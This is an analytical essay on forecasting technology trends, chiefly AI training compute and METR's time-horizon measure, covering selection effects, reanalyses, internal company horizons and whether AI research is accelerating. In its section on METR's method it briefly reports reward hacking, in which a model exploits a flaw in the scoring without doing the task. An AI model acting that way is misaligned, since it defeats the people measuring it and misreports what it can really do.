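Lithography complicates both positions. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, which never replaced optical lithography in mass production. SemiWiki, a semiconductor trade site, blames this mostly on the false belief that optical methods could not print features smaller than 0.25 microns. The sceptics were wrong about the bottleneck, and X-ray lithography failed because optical lithography kept improving. Henderson cites earlier cases of old technologies improving under threat, including household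 iceboxes after electric refrigerators arrived.

The eventual successor was extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses a much shorter wavelength. It was so late that EE Journal (2014) reported continuing doubts about whether it would ever be ready. Semiconductor Digest had used a "Concorde analogy" to argue that 193-nanometre light was an economic limit for chips, just as the speed of sound had been for airliners. Chipmakers nevertheless began using EUV in volume production around 2019. The analogy was reasonable, but it relied on one famous stall and gave too little weight to how much more customers would pay for better chips than for faster flights.

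Forecasters can estimate the probability that a successor technology will be ready in time, instead of assuming that one always or never will be. Suppose the current approach has a 30% chance of reaching its limit within ten years, and a 60% chance of having a successor ready if it does. The chance of a long stall is then $0.3 \times 0.4$, or 12%. The 60% estimate should depend on whether a candidate already works outside the laboratory, who is paying for it, and whether it avoids the obstacle that would stop the current approach.

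### Extrapolation without a cause

Some critics argue that extending a trend without explaining it provides no evidence. The physicist David Deutsch took this view in his talk *A new way to explain explanation* (2009). If somebody predicts that a statistical trend will continue but offers no hard-to-alter account of its cause, he said, "you're being told a wizard did it."

Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose about 300-fold in three years, from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in 2026. Another six years at that rate would take it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the current output of the world economy. The trend has to break before then, but the revenue figures can't be used to predict when. A forecast that extends the trend by only six months could still be good.

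Hindcasts are the best evidence against the stronger claim, that extrapolation is worthless. Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts for dozens of technologies used no causal model, yet showed no clear bias for up to 11 years. But because of how they chose their sample, the result supports extrapolation for improving technologies more than for trends in general. Forecasters also can't use it to identify which trend will be the next exception.

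Causal forecasts are not automatically better. The lithography experts had a correct formula and a clear mechanism, and were wrong for more than 15 years. The semiconductor roadmap's compilers had fitted its detailed transistor model to the existing trend, so the model only reproduced that trend. Borkar's warning about heat was much better. A causal account helps most when it gives a checkable number, such as how many watts the next chip will use.

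Researchers also don't agree on why steady trends are so common. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) proposes an explanation based on how a technology's parts depend on each other. In its model, a technology improves steadily when its costs are spread evenly over many components. The paper suggests that forecasters might estimate a rate of improvement from the design itself. If the model is right, they would have a reason to trust some smooth trends more than others before seeing how they end.

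## Which AI trends have held and which have changed

Forecasters often extend two AI trends, growth in training compute and growth in METR's time horizon. Neither has stalled, but compute growth slowed around 2018 and time horizon growth sped up around 2024. Anyone who extended the earlier rates would have overestimated compute and underestimated the time horizon.

### Training compute since 2012

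In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Their series ran from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing system that used about 300,000 times as much compute, which is about 18 doublings in five years.

At that rate, compute grows 11.5-fold a year. Amodei and Hernandez thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon, partly because of the precedent of other exponential trends in computing. Survivorship bias weakens this kind of comparison. They had also hand-picked their data points, choosing well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time.

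Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, repeated the exercise in 2024 with far more data. It counted a model as "frontier" if its training compute was among the ten largest when it was released. Growth in frontier training compute had slowed around 2018 to about 4.2-fold a year, a doubling every 5.8 months. Extending the old rate from 2018 to 2024 would have given a forecast more than 400 times too high, even though compute kept growing much faster than Moore's law.

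Compute estimates scatter widely around any trend line, so a bend can appear by chance. Epoch tests for a break by comparing how well one growth rate and two growth rates fit the data. Two rates always fit at least as well, because the analyst can choose where to put the bend, so a fair test penalises the extra freedom. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for doing this, a bend must cut the squared error by about 9% to count as real in a series of 100 models, and by 28% in a series of 17. The test can therefore miss a real break in a short series.

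Forecasters could have seen in 2018 that the old rate was hard to sustain, because it failed the test for growing inputs. Suppose a training run cost $1 million that year and the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years. If training compute had kept growing 11.5-fold a year, a run would have cost about $290 billion by 2024, compared with about $690 million at 4.2-fold a year.

The trend has since become harder to follow because leading companies rarely publish their training compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

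Epoch put the training compute of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about $2\times10^{25}$ operations. Three years of growth at 4.2-fold a year would bring that to about $1.5\times10^{27}$, at least 15 times what most of the 2026 Claude models used. Other companies may have stayed on the trend while Anthropic fell below it. Or growth may have slowed across the industry without outsiders noticing, especially if they guess a model's compute partly from its abilities. Kaplan's statement covers only one company, so it can't show which of these happened.

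Training compute has become a poor proxy for capability. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do, although he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Epoch chooses frontier models by their training compute, so its sample can miss a model that leads in capability but was trained with modest compute.

### How METR computes a time horizon

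METR measures ability more directly, by giving AI models tasks that people have also done. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, usually collecting about four attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had too few valid attempts for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

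Each AI model then attempts every task six times. METR checks the results for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring without doing the task, and reviewers rescore suspicious attempts. Finally METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes people $t$ minutes, $\alpha$ is higher for more capable models, and $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which $p$ is one half, so $\log_2 t = \alpha/\beta$ at that length.

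A model with a two-hour time horizon and a $\beta$ of 0.6 succeeds on about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. It reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks of 24 minutes or less. A forecast of the time horizon therefore has to specify the success rate it assumes.

Near its 50% horizon, a model can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, the model always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

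### From seven months to under four

METR's first report, in March 2025, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates give shorter doubling times, but they cover different periods and sets of tasks.

| Published | Tasks | Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Original set | Since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
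| January 2026 | Original set | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| January 2026 | Enlarged set | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| January 2026 | Enlarged set | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | Longer and more open-ended tasks added | Recent models | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The speed-up was hard to recognise at first. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the time horizon had doubled every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. The change looks gradual, although the single-year estimates rest on very few models. Greenblatt had earlier seen fairly compelling arguments for much faster progress, which might have brought the horizon to eight hours by that August, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours.

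The November 2026 update came from Kinniment and colleagues at METR. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the 3.6-month doubling time and cites the news site The Information for the finding that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

The doubling time in METR's first report was seven months, and the pace has nearly doubled since then. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) incorrectly gives the original figure as four months, which would make the new rate look like almost the same trend.

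A rough hindcast shows which rate did best over the past year. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. A year of growth would raise that to about 19 hours with a doubling time of 196 days (METR's more exact figure for the whole period since 2019), 53 hours with 3.6 months, and 91 hours with 89 days. A working week is about 40 hours, which is twice the forecast from the long-run rate and less than half the forecast from the fastest one. The 3.6-month rate comes closest, which is expected because METR estimated it after seeing the results.

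In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra recalls forecasting in January 2026 that the horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. The November result is near the top of that range. To allow for a faster trend, Cotra had raised the long-run forecast only from just under 20 hours to 24.

The new doubling time of 3.6 months is longer than the 89 days METR reported in January, but this isn't good evidence of a slowdown because the two estimates use different tasks, and the older set had become too easy to measure the best models well. For Claude Opus 4.6, the central estimate of the time horizon was 12 hours, and Cotra gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons would take more than a year to grow from the bottom of that range to the top.

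### Selection inside the series

METR fits its trend only to models that set a record when they came out. In the original data, 17 of 33 models did. This rule suits forecasters who want to know what the best model can do, but it could hide a stall. If no model beat the record for two years, the trend line would gain no new points and stay as steep as before. Forecasters therefore need to check how much time has passed since the last record, though the gaps have been short so far.

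The rule also favors models whose measurements happen to be too high. Suppose three companies each release an equally good model, and each measurement is typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the highest of the three estimates will typically be about 40% too high. With ten such models, it will typically be almost 90% too high. Testing more models could therefore create some apparent growth, but going from three models to ten adds only about 0.4 of a doubling, while the time horizon has doubled about 13 times since 2019.

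METR doesn't test every leading model. By August 2026 it had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It prefers models that matter for judging the risks of autonomous AI, and it advises readers not to assume that its list includes all the most capable ones. The fund databases lost their worst performers, but leaving out weak models can't raise METR's record time horizon. That record can only be too low, if a strong model is missing.

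The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. A program has to be able to check the answers, and such tasks are the easiest to train models on because developers can reward correct answers automatically. shash42 (2025) points out in *How to game the METR plot* that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time. Most were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, and OpenAI had said publicly that it was training its coding models for such work. One or two extra successes would have raised a model's horizon noticeably. This matters even if companies aren't aiming at METR's graph, since they have their own reasons to improve at coding.

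The November update tested models on tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Earlier METR studies had found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. METR also found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though at very different levels. Selecting checkable tasks therefore clearly raises the horizon, but it's less clear that it makes the horizon grow faster.

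METR also has to replace its tasks as models improve. If it had kept the original set, the best models would eventually have solved nearly every task, and their scores would have levelled off as if AI progress had stalled. METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those.

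The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. As a result, the enlarged set gives a shorter doubling time since 2024, even though no new models were added. METR attributes the change to a slightly different mix of task difficulty, and acknowledges that it had no strict rule for choosing tasks.

The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. But METR had not retested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it joined their old scores to the new scores for later models. This splicing partly explains why the figure was stable, since it reused the same early points. The splice is fairly safe because METR chose human working time as its unit before it saw the later scores. It will become riskier if METR has to estimate the length of more and more tasks without timing anyone.

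### The October 2026 reanalysis

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested METR's curve on data it had not been fitted to. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve and fitted both versions to results from 26 AI models. They split the 228 tasks into five groups, keeping each of the 79 families of similar tasks together. They then repeatedly fitted both versions to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth.

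The flexible curve predicted better on all 12 measures. Much of this advantage came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which is within the range where task difficulty barely rises. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the correction changes the trend's earlier values more than its latest ones.

They also found that repeated attempts provide less information than they seem to. If METR's formula were right and attempts were independent, a model would get the same result every time on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure is 83%. A model that solves a task once will usually solve it again, so METR learns little more from six attempts than from one or two.

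Their statistical model also gives each AI a general ability score that isn't measured in units of time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly on a logarithmic scale. The same progress therefore appears as exponential growth when measured by time horizon and as a nearly linear rise when measured by ability score.

Nguyen and Fithian warn that nobody knows whether the roughly straight relationship between task length and difficulty continues beyond 30 hours. The horizon could jump without much improvement in ability if ten-week tasks are barely harder for AI than one-week tasks, or appear to stall while ability keeps rising if they are much harder. The relationship is also weak in some other fields. METR found that human working time was a poor predictor of whether a model would succeed at tasks about understanding video.

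Errors in the human times are another possible weakness. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47% but barely change the doubling time. The doubling time could be wrong, however, if METR gave its longest tasks to its strongest testers. Those tasks would take an ordinary expert longer than their recorded times, so the horizons of recent models would be too short and true growth would be faster than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

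### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these benchmark results with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. He converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, into METR-style horizons at 80% success. This gives 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September 2026. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

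The ratios fall to 33 and 41, still very large, when Naam compares the companies' own models with their converted scores. This comparison is fairer because it doesn't set one company's internal work against another company's best model. Naam suggests that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because the scoring has to be automatic, while real research is messier.

One of three objections Naam lists from critics is that the Epoch index may be the wrong starting point. His 26.7 hours is a conversion from other benchmarks, not a METR measurement, and small conversion errors grow quickly on an exponential scale. But an error would have to be enormous to account for a 33-fold gap by itself.

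Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. This could explain why the ratios for the leading models are about four times as high as those for the companies' own models. It can't explain the remaining gap, which comes from comparing each company's models with themselves.

The most interesting objection is that some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible. Even a few such tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. The model discussed above has a horizon of two hours at 50% success and 24 minutes at 80%. If 15% of its tasks were impossible regardless of length, it would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would cut its 80% horizon from 24 minutes to about 5. Its 50% horizon would shrink much less, from 120 minutes to about 80. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

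Differences in how tasks are timed may add to the gap. METR's testers are closer to new hires than to experienced staff, so METR thinks its task lengths are probably too long. If the companies timed jobs by how long their own engineers would need, the same work would count as a shorter task. Impossible tasks and timing could together explain much of the gap, but the benchmark figure still wouldn't be a good guide to office work, because managers need to know what AI can do reliably on the tasks their staff actually have, including badly defined ones.

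A constant gap would also matter less for forecasting than its size suggests. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if internal horizons grew at the benchmark rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, real work would trail the benchmark by about 18 months.

Naam's stronger claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend predict. At 3.6 months per doubling, it should have slightly more than doubled. A fixed share of impossible tasks can't explain the difference, because it would lower the horizon without slowing its growth. As the models improved, staff might have given them harder jobs, which would hide some progress. Four months of data from one company are too little to tell whether this explains the slower growth, but another year of the same figures would be better evidence about useful work than extending the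 benchmark further.

### Is progress speeding up again?

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

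A steadily rising index is consistent with METR's exponential. If the index resembles the ability scores in the October reanalysis, a straight line on it corresponds to a constant doubling time for the time horizon. That line would be evidence against a shortening doubling time, at least at Google DeepMind. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, said in late November that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in recent gains.

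METR reached a different result for Anthropic in an assessment published in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

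Both companies' results could be right, since one lab can speed up while another does not. But the assessment of Anthropic covers only about a year of faster progress, and its range includes a fairly modest change. If ability across the field had started rising twice as fast in late 2025, the time horizon should now double about every two months, judging by the 109-day doubling time on METR's original tasks. The November figure of 3.6 months shows no such speedup, although it may average the latest models with older ones.

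## Correcting an AI forecast for missing stalls

A forecaster can correct for missing stalls and still use the trend. For METR's time horizon over the next two years, the correction leaves the central forecast unchanged but adds a real chance of a much lower figure. The forecast should also allow for faster growth, because several prominent AI forecasts have been too low.

The correction takes seven steps:

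1. Fix the measure, its growth rate and the date the trend began.
2. Write the rule for choosing comparable trends before looking at how they turned out.
3. Include the trends that stalled and the series that somebody stopped updating.
4. Set the probability that the trend will have broken by each future date.
5. Adjust those probabilities for known causes.
6. Allow for faster growth as well as stalls.
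7. Record the forecast and score it.

### Choosing the measure and the comparison group

Suppose a forecaster predicts the longest 50% time horizon that METR will have published by December 2028, starting from about 40 hours (one working week) and assuming a doubling time of 3.6 months. The forecaster needs a rule for changes to METR's tasks, because such a change could decide whether the forecast looks right. METR reports that the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate with the original tasks to 2.3 times with the enlarged set. If METR stops publishing time horizons, the forecast should count as unresolved, not as a stall.

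The trend is about seven years old if it began with GPT-2, or 35 months old if it began with the speed-up at the start of 2024. The worked forecast uses both ages.

A selection rule might include every AI series in a public database that had three years of data by the end of 2020 and was growing by at least 20% a year. Epoch AI keeps suitable records, which cover more than 3,200 AI systems going back to 1950 and results from over 40 benchmarks. A benchmark that levels off near a perfect score should not count as a stall.

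Suppose the rule selects 40 series, of which 30 are still growing, 4 have stalled and 6 have had no updates for years. The share that has stalled is between 10%, if all six are still growing, and 25%, if none are. Reporting both figures is more honest than dropping the six series.

Nobody seems to have compiled such a list for AI. The forecast below instead uses Lindy's law, which requires only the trend's age, and the hazard rate of 3.9% a year from the list of plateaus.

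### A two-year forecast for the time horizon

If nothing interrupts the trend, the time horizon will grow over 24 months by a factor of

$$2^{24/3.6} \approx 102$$

That would take it from 40 hours to about 4,100, or roughly two years of full-time work.

If growth stops after $s$ months, the factor is only $2^{s/3.6}$. If the doubling time instead lengthens to seven months, as in METR's first report, the factor is

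$$2^{\,s/3.6\,+\,(24-s)/7}$$

Under Lindy's law, a seven-year-old trend has a 10% chance of breaking within 9.3 months. If growth stopped completely at that point, the time horizon would stay at six times its current length. That sixfold growth is the forecast's 10th percentile, meaning the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below it. The table gives growth factors over the two years.

| Assumption | Chance of a break within 24 months | Median | 10th percentile if growth stops | 10th percentile if growth slows |
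|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 0% | 102 | 102 | 102 |
| Hazard rate of 3.9% a year | 7.6% | 102 | 102 | 102 |
| Lindy's law, age 7 years | 22% | 102 | 6 | 26 |
| Lindy's law, age 35 months | 41% | 102 | 2 | 15 |

The median doesn't move because the chance of a break stays below one half in every row, but the lower tail moves a lot. At the 10th percentile, a full stop would leave the time horizon at two to six working weeks, while a slowdown would leave it at about four to six months. With the 3.9% hazard rate, the correction shows only below the 10th percentile, and a full stop gives a 5th percentile of 20.

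In a longer forecast of five years, the median falls too, because a trend aged 35 months has a 63% chance of breaking in that time. If breaks are full stops, the median falls from a factor of about 104,000 to about 840.

In a two-year forecast, the median depends more on the growth rate than on the chance of a stall. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, used doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months. These imply growth by factors of 64 and 40 over two years, compared with nearly 300 for METR's 89-day doubling time.

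### Adjusting for causes and faster growth

On the five causal tests, the time horizon does well for users' gains. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. The time horizon does reasonably well for independent routes, because progress can come from more compute, better algorithms or AI help with research. But all three need chips for experiments, so a chip shortage could slow them together. The time horizon does worse as a measure, because it favours tasks that a program can check.

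Since the tests rest on six cases, they shouldn't move the forecast far. One reasonable limit is to no more than double or halve the odds of a break. For a seven-year-old trend, doubling the odds would raise the chance of a break from 22% to 36%, and halving them would lower it to 13%. If a break stops the trend entirely, the forecast's 10th percentile would be about 3 with doubled odds and about 33 with halved odds.

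Growth could also speed up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well several curves predicted data they had not been fitted to. The researchers found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

The time horizon might also jump because of how people divide work. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra points out that very few jobs are inherently a year long, since most big projects break down into shorter tasks. An AI system that reliably completes two-week tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by splitting them up. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a project well requires understanding the whole.

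To combine these possibilities, suppose the chance of a break is still 22%, with slowdowns twice as likely as full stops. Suppose there is also a 15% chance that the doubling time halves to 1.8 months, on a date equally likely to fall anywhere in the two years.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth factor | 20 | 102 | 470 |
| Time horizon | 800 hours | 4,100 hours | 19,000 hours |

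The weights are judgements, and the upper end is very sensitive to them. Raising the chance of a speed-up to 30% lifts the 90th percentile to about 2,200 but does not change the other two figures. The range is also too narrow, because it treats the starting point and the current doubling time as known.

### Scoring the forecast

The forecaster should turn the distribution into questions with clear answers, such as whether METR will publish a 50% time horizon of at least 1,000 hours by December 2028. The combined forecast gives this an 88% chance, whereas it would be certain if growth continued unbroken.

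One result can't show whether the correction helped. Suppose a corrected forecast gives a break a 22% chance and an uncorrected one gives it no chance. If the trend continues, their Brier scores are 0.05 and 0, so the uncorrected forecast scores better. If the trend breaks, the scores are 0.61 and 1. If 22% of such trends break, the corrected forecasts will average 0.17 and the uncorrected ones 0.22. The correction therefore looks like a mistake nearly four times out of five, and its advantage appears only over many forecasts.

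### Epoch's 2022 projection

Epoch AI's 2022 projection of training compute already included an end to the trend. Compute had been doubling every six months, compared with every 20 months earlier. Spending can't outgrow the economy for long, so Epoch's researchers asked how soon growth would return to the slower rate. Their answer depended on how fast chips got cheaper.

| Time for the cost of compute to fall tenfold | Further years of fast growth | Weight |
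|---|---|---|
| 12 years | About 8 | 75% |
| 7 years | About 12 | 20% |
| 4 years | About 18 | 5% |

They then simulated 10,000 paths, each with its own growth rates and slowdown date. The median for 2030 was $10^{28.67}$ operations. The bottom of the range was about 90 times lower than the median and the top only about 6 times higher, so allowing for a slowdown stretched the lower tail, as it does for the time horizon.

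The projection for 2025 was too low. Its median for the largest model was about $8\times10^{25}$ operations, with a range of $2\times10^{25}$ to $1.4\times10^{26}$. According to Epoch AI, xAI passed $10^{26}$ with Grok-3 in February 2025. Later that year it released Grok 4, which used about $5\times10^{26}$, six times the median and more than three times the top of the range.

The assumed slowdown explains only a small part of the miss. By 2025 it had lowered the projection by a factor of about 1.4 in the eight-year scenario. Compute for leading language models grew about fivefold a year, not the fourfold that a six-month doubling time implies, which explains another factor of two over three years. The rest may come from the starting point, or from comparing a trend fitted to many models with the single largest model.

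Epoch's researchers called the figures "projections, not predictions", so treating them as a failed forecast would be unfair. They are still a useful warning, because the simulations included a slowdown in growth but no acceleration. A forecast of capability would have been affected less. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

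### The cost of leaning towards slower progress

Cotra's best-known forecast, a 2020 report called *Biological Anchors*, shows how large an error a cautious adjustment can cause. It estimated when AI developers would have enough effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, to match human abilities. The central estimate was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the inputs with later data. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

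Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%. The main evidence available in 2020 was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra lowered the figure because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, so progress on harder problems might be slower.

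The worry about selected data was sensible, but the adjustment moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where easy gains remain, than on a task that AI systems already do well. On a logarithmic scale, the cautious adjustment accounts for about a third of the error and the choice of benchmark for the rest. With the later data, a 2023 revision of the model by the researcher Tom Davidson gives a median date of 2030 instead of 2043.

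Cotra's January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year was also too low. A few weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra then guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

METR's November result of about a working week lies between the two forecasts. If its new tasks are comparable with the old ones, the January forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7 and the revised guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5, which suggests that the forecaster overcorrected both before and after the surprise.

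### AI Futures' November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project changed its dates several times in 2026. In April, its two lead forecasters made their median dates for automated coding about a year and a half earlier, one moving to mid-2028 and the other to mid-2030, mostly because they now assumed faster growth in the time horizon. In August, they changed their dates only slightly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also began using other evidence, such as how much AI speeds up programmers. They were unsure which time horizon would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite one would.

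The largest change came in November, after METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's figures that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% in their most aggressive forecast. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define that milestone as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team without AI.

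The main reason to allow for acceleration is that AI research can speed itself up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what doubling the pace of progress would require. If training compute grows no faster than before, all the extra progress has to come from algorithms, which must improve two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, that speedup requires four to nine times as much work. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra suggests that AI may already multiply researchers' work by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimated a factor of twelve.

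Lifland and colleagues support the 2027 date with several extrapolations, whose central dates run from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these extrapolations is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use data from the same company over roughly the same year. Lifland and colleagues got the February date by keeping only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later.

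METR's estimate is uncertain. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The public figures, given in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), put the growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

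### What a sceptic can answer

Sceptics can point out that the public record doesn't yet require a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz, who believes progress is accelerating, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate. The case for faster growth depends on unreleased models. A single jump would raise the time horizon above the old trend once, while a faster rate would keep widening the gap, so another year of public releases should help distinguish them.

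The cause of the acceleration is also open to dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks more compute for experiments probably drove much of it. If so, a shortage of chips or money could end it more easily. Tadepalli adds that METR studied only the automation of AI research. AI that exceeds experts in every field may also need data from outside AI research, which could take much longer to collect.

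In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes a position between the two camps. If extra research work has already doubled the pace without a matching acceleration in compute, the strongest claims about compute as a bottleneck are wrong, though compute could still become one later. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but is only moderately more confident than before that progress would then keep accelerating.

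Naam gives sceptics their best evidence about everyday work. The original *AI 2027* scenario implied time horizons more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's tasks. But this gap doesn't show that the benchmark trend will stall.

To lower the median two-year forecast from hundredfold growth to tenfold, a sceptic would have to believe there is an even chance that the time horizon stops growing altogether within 12 months. Lindy's law gives odds that high only for a trend that is one year old, so the sceptic would need to identify a specific obstacle, as Borkar did with the heat from processors.
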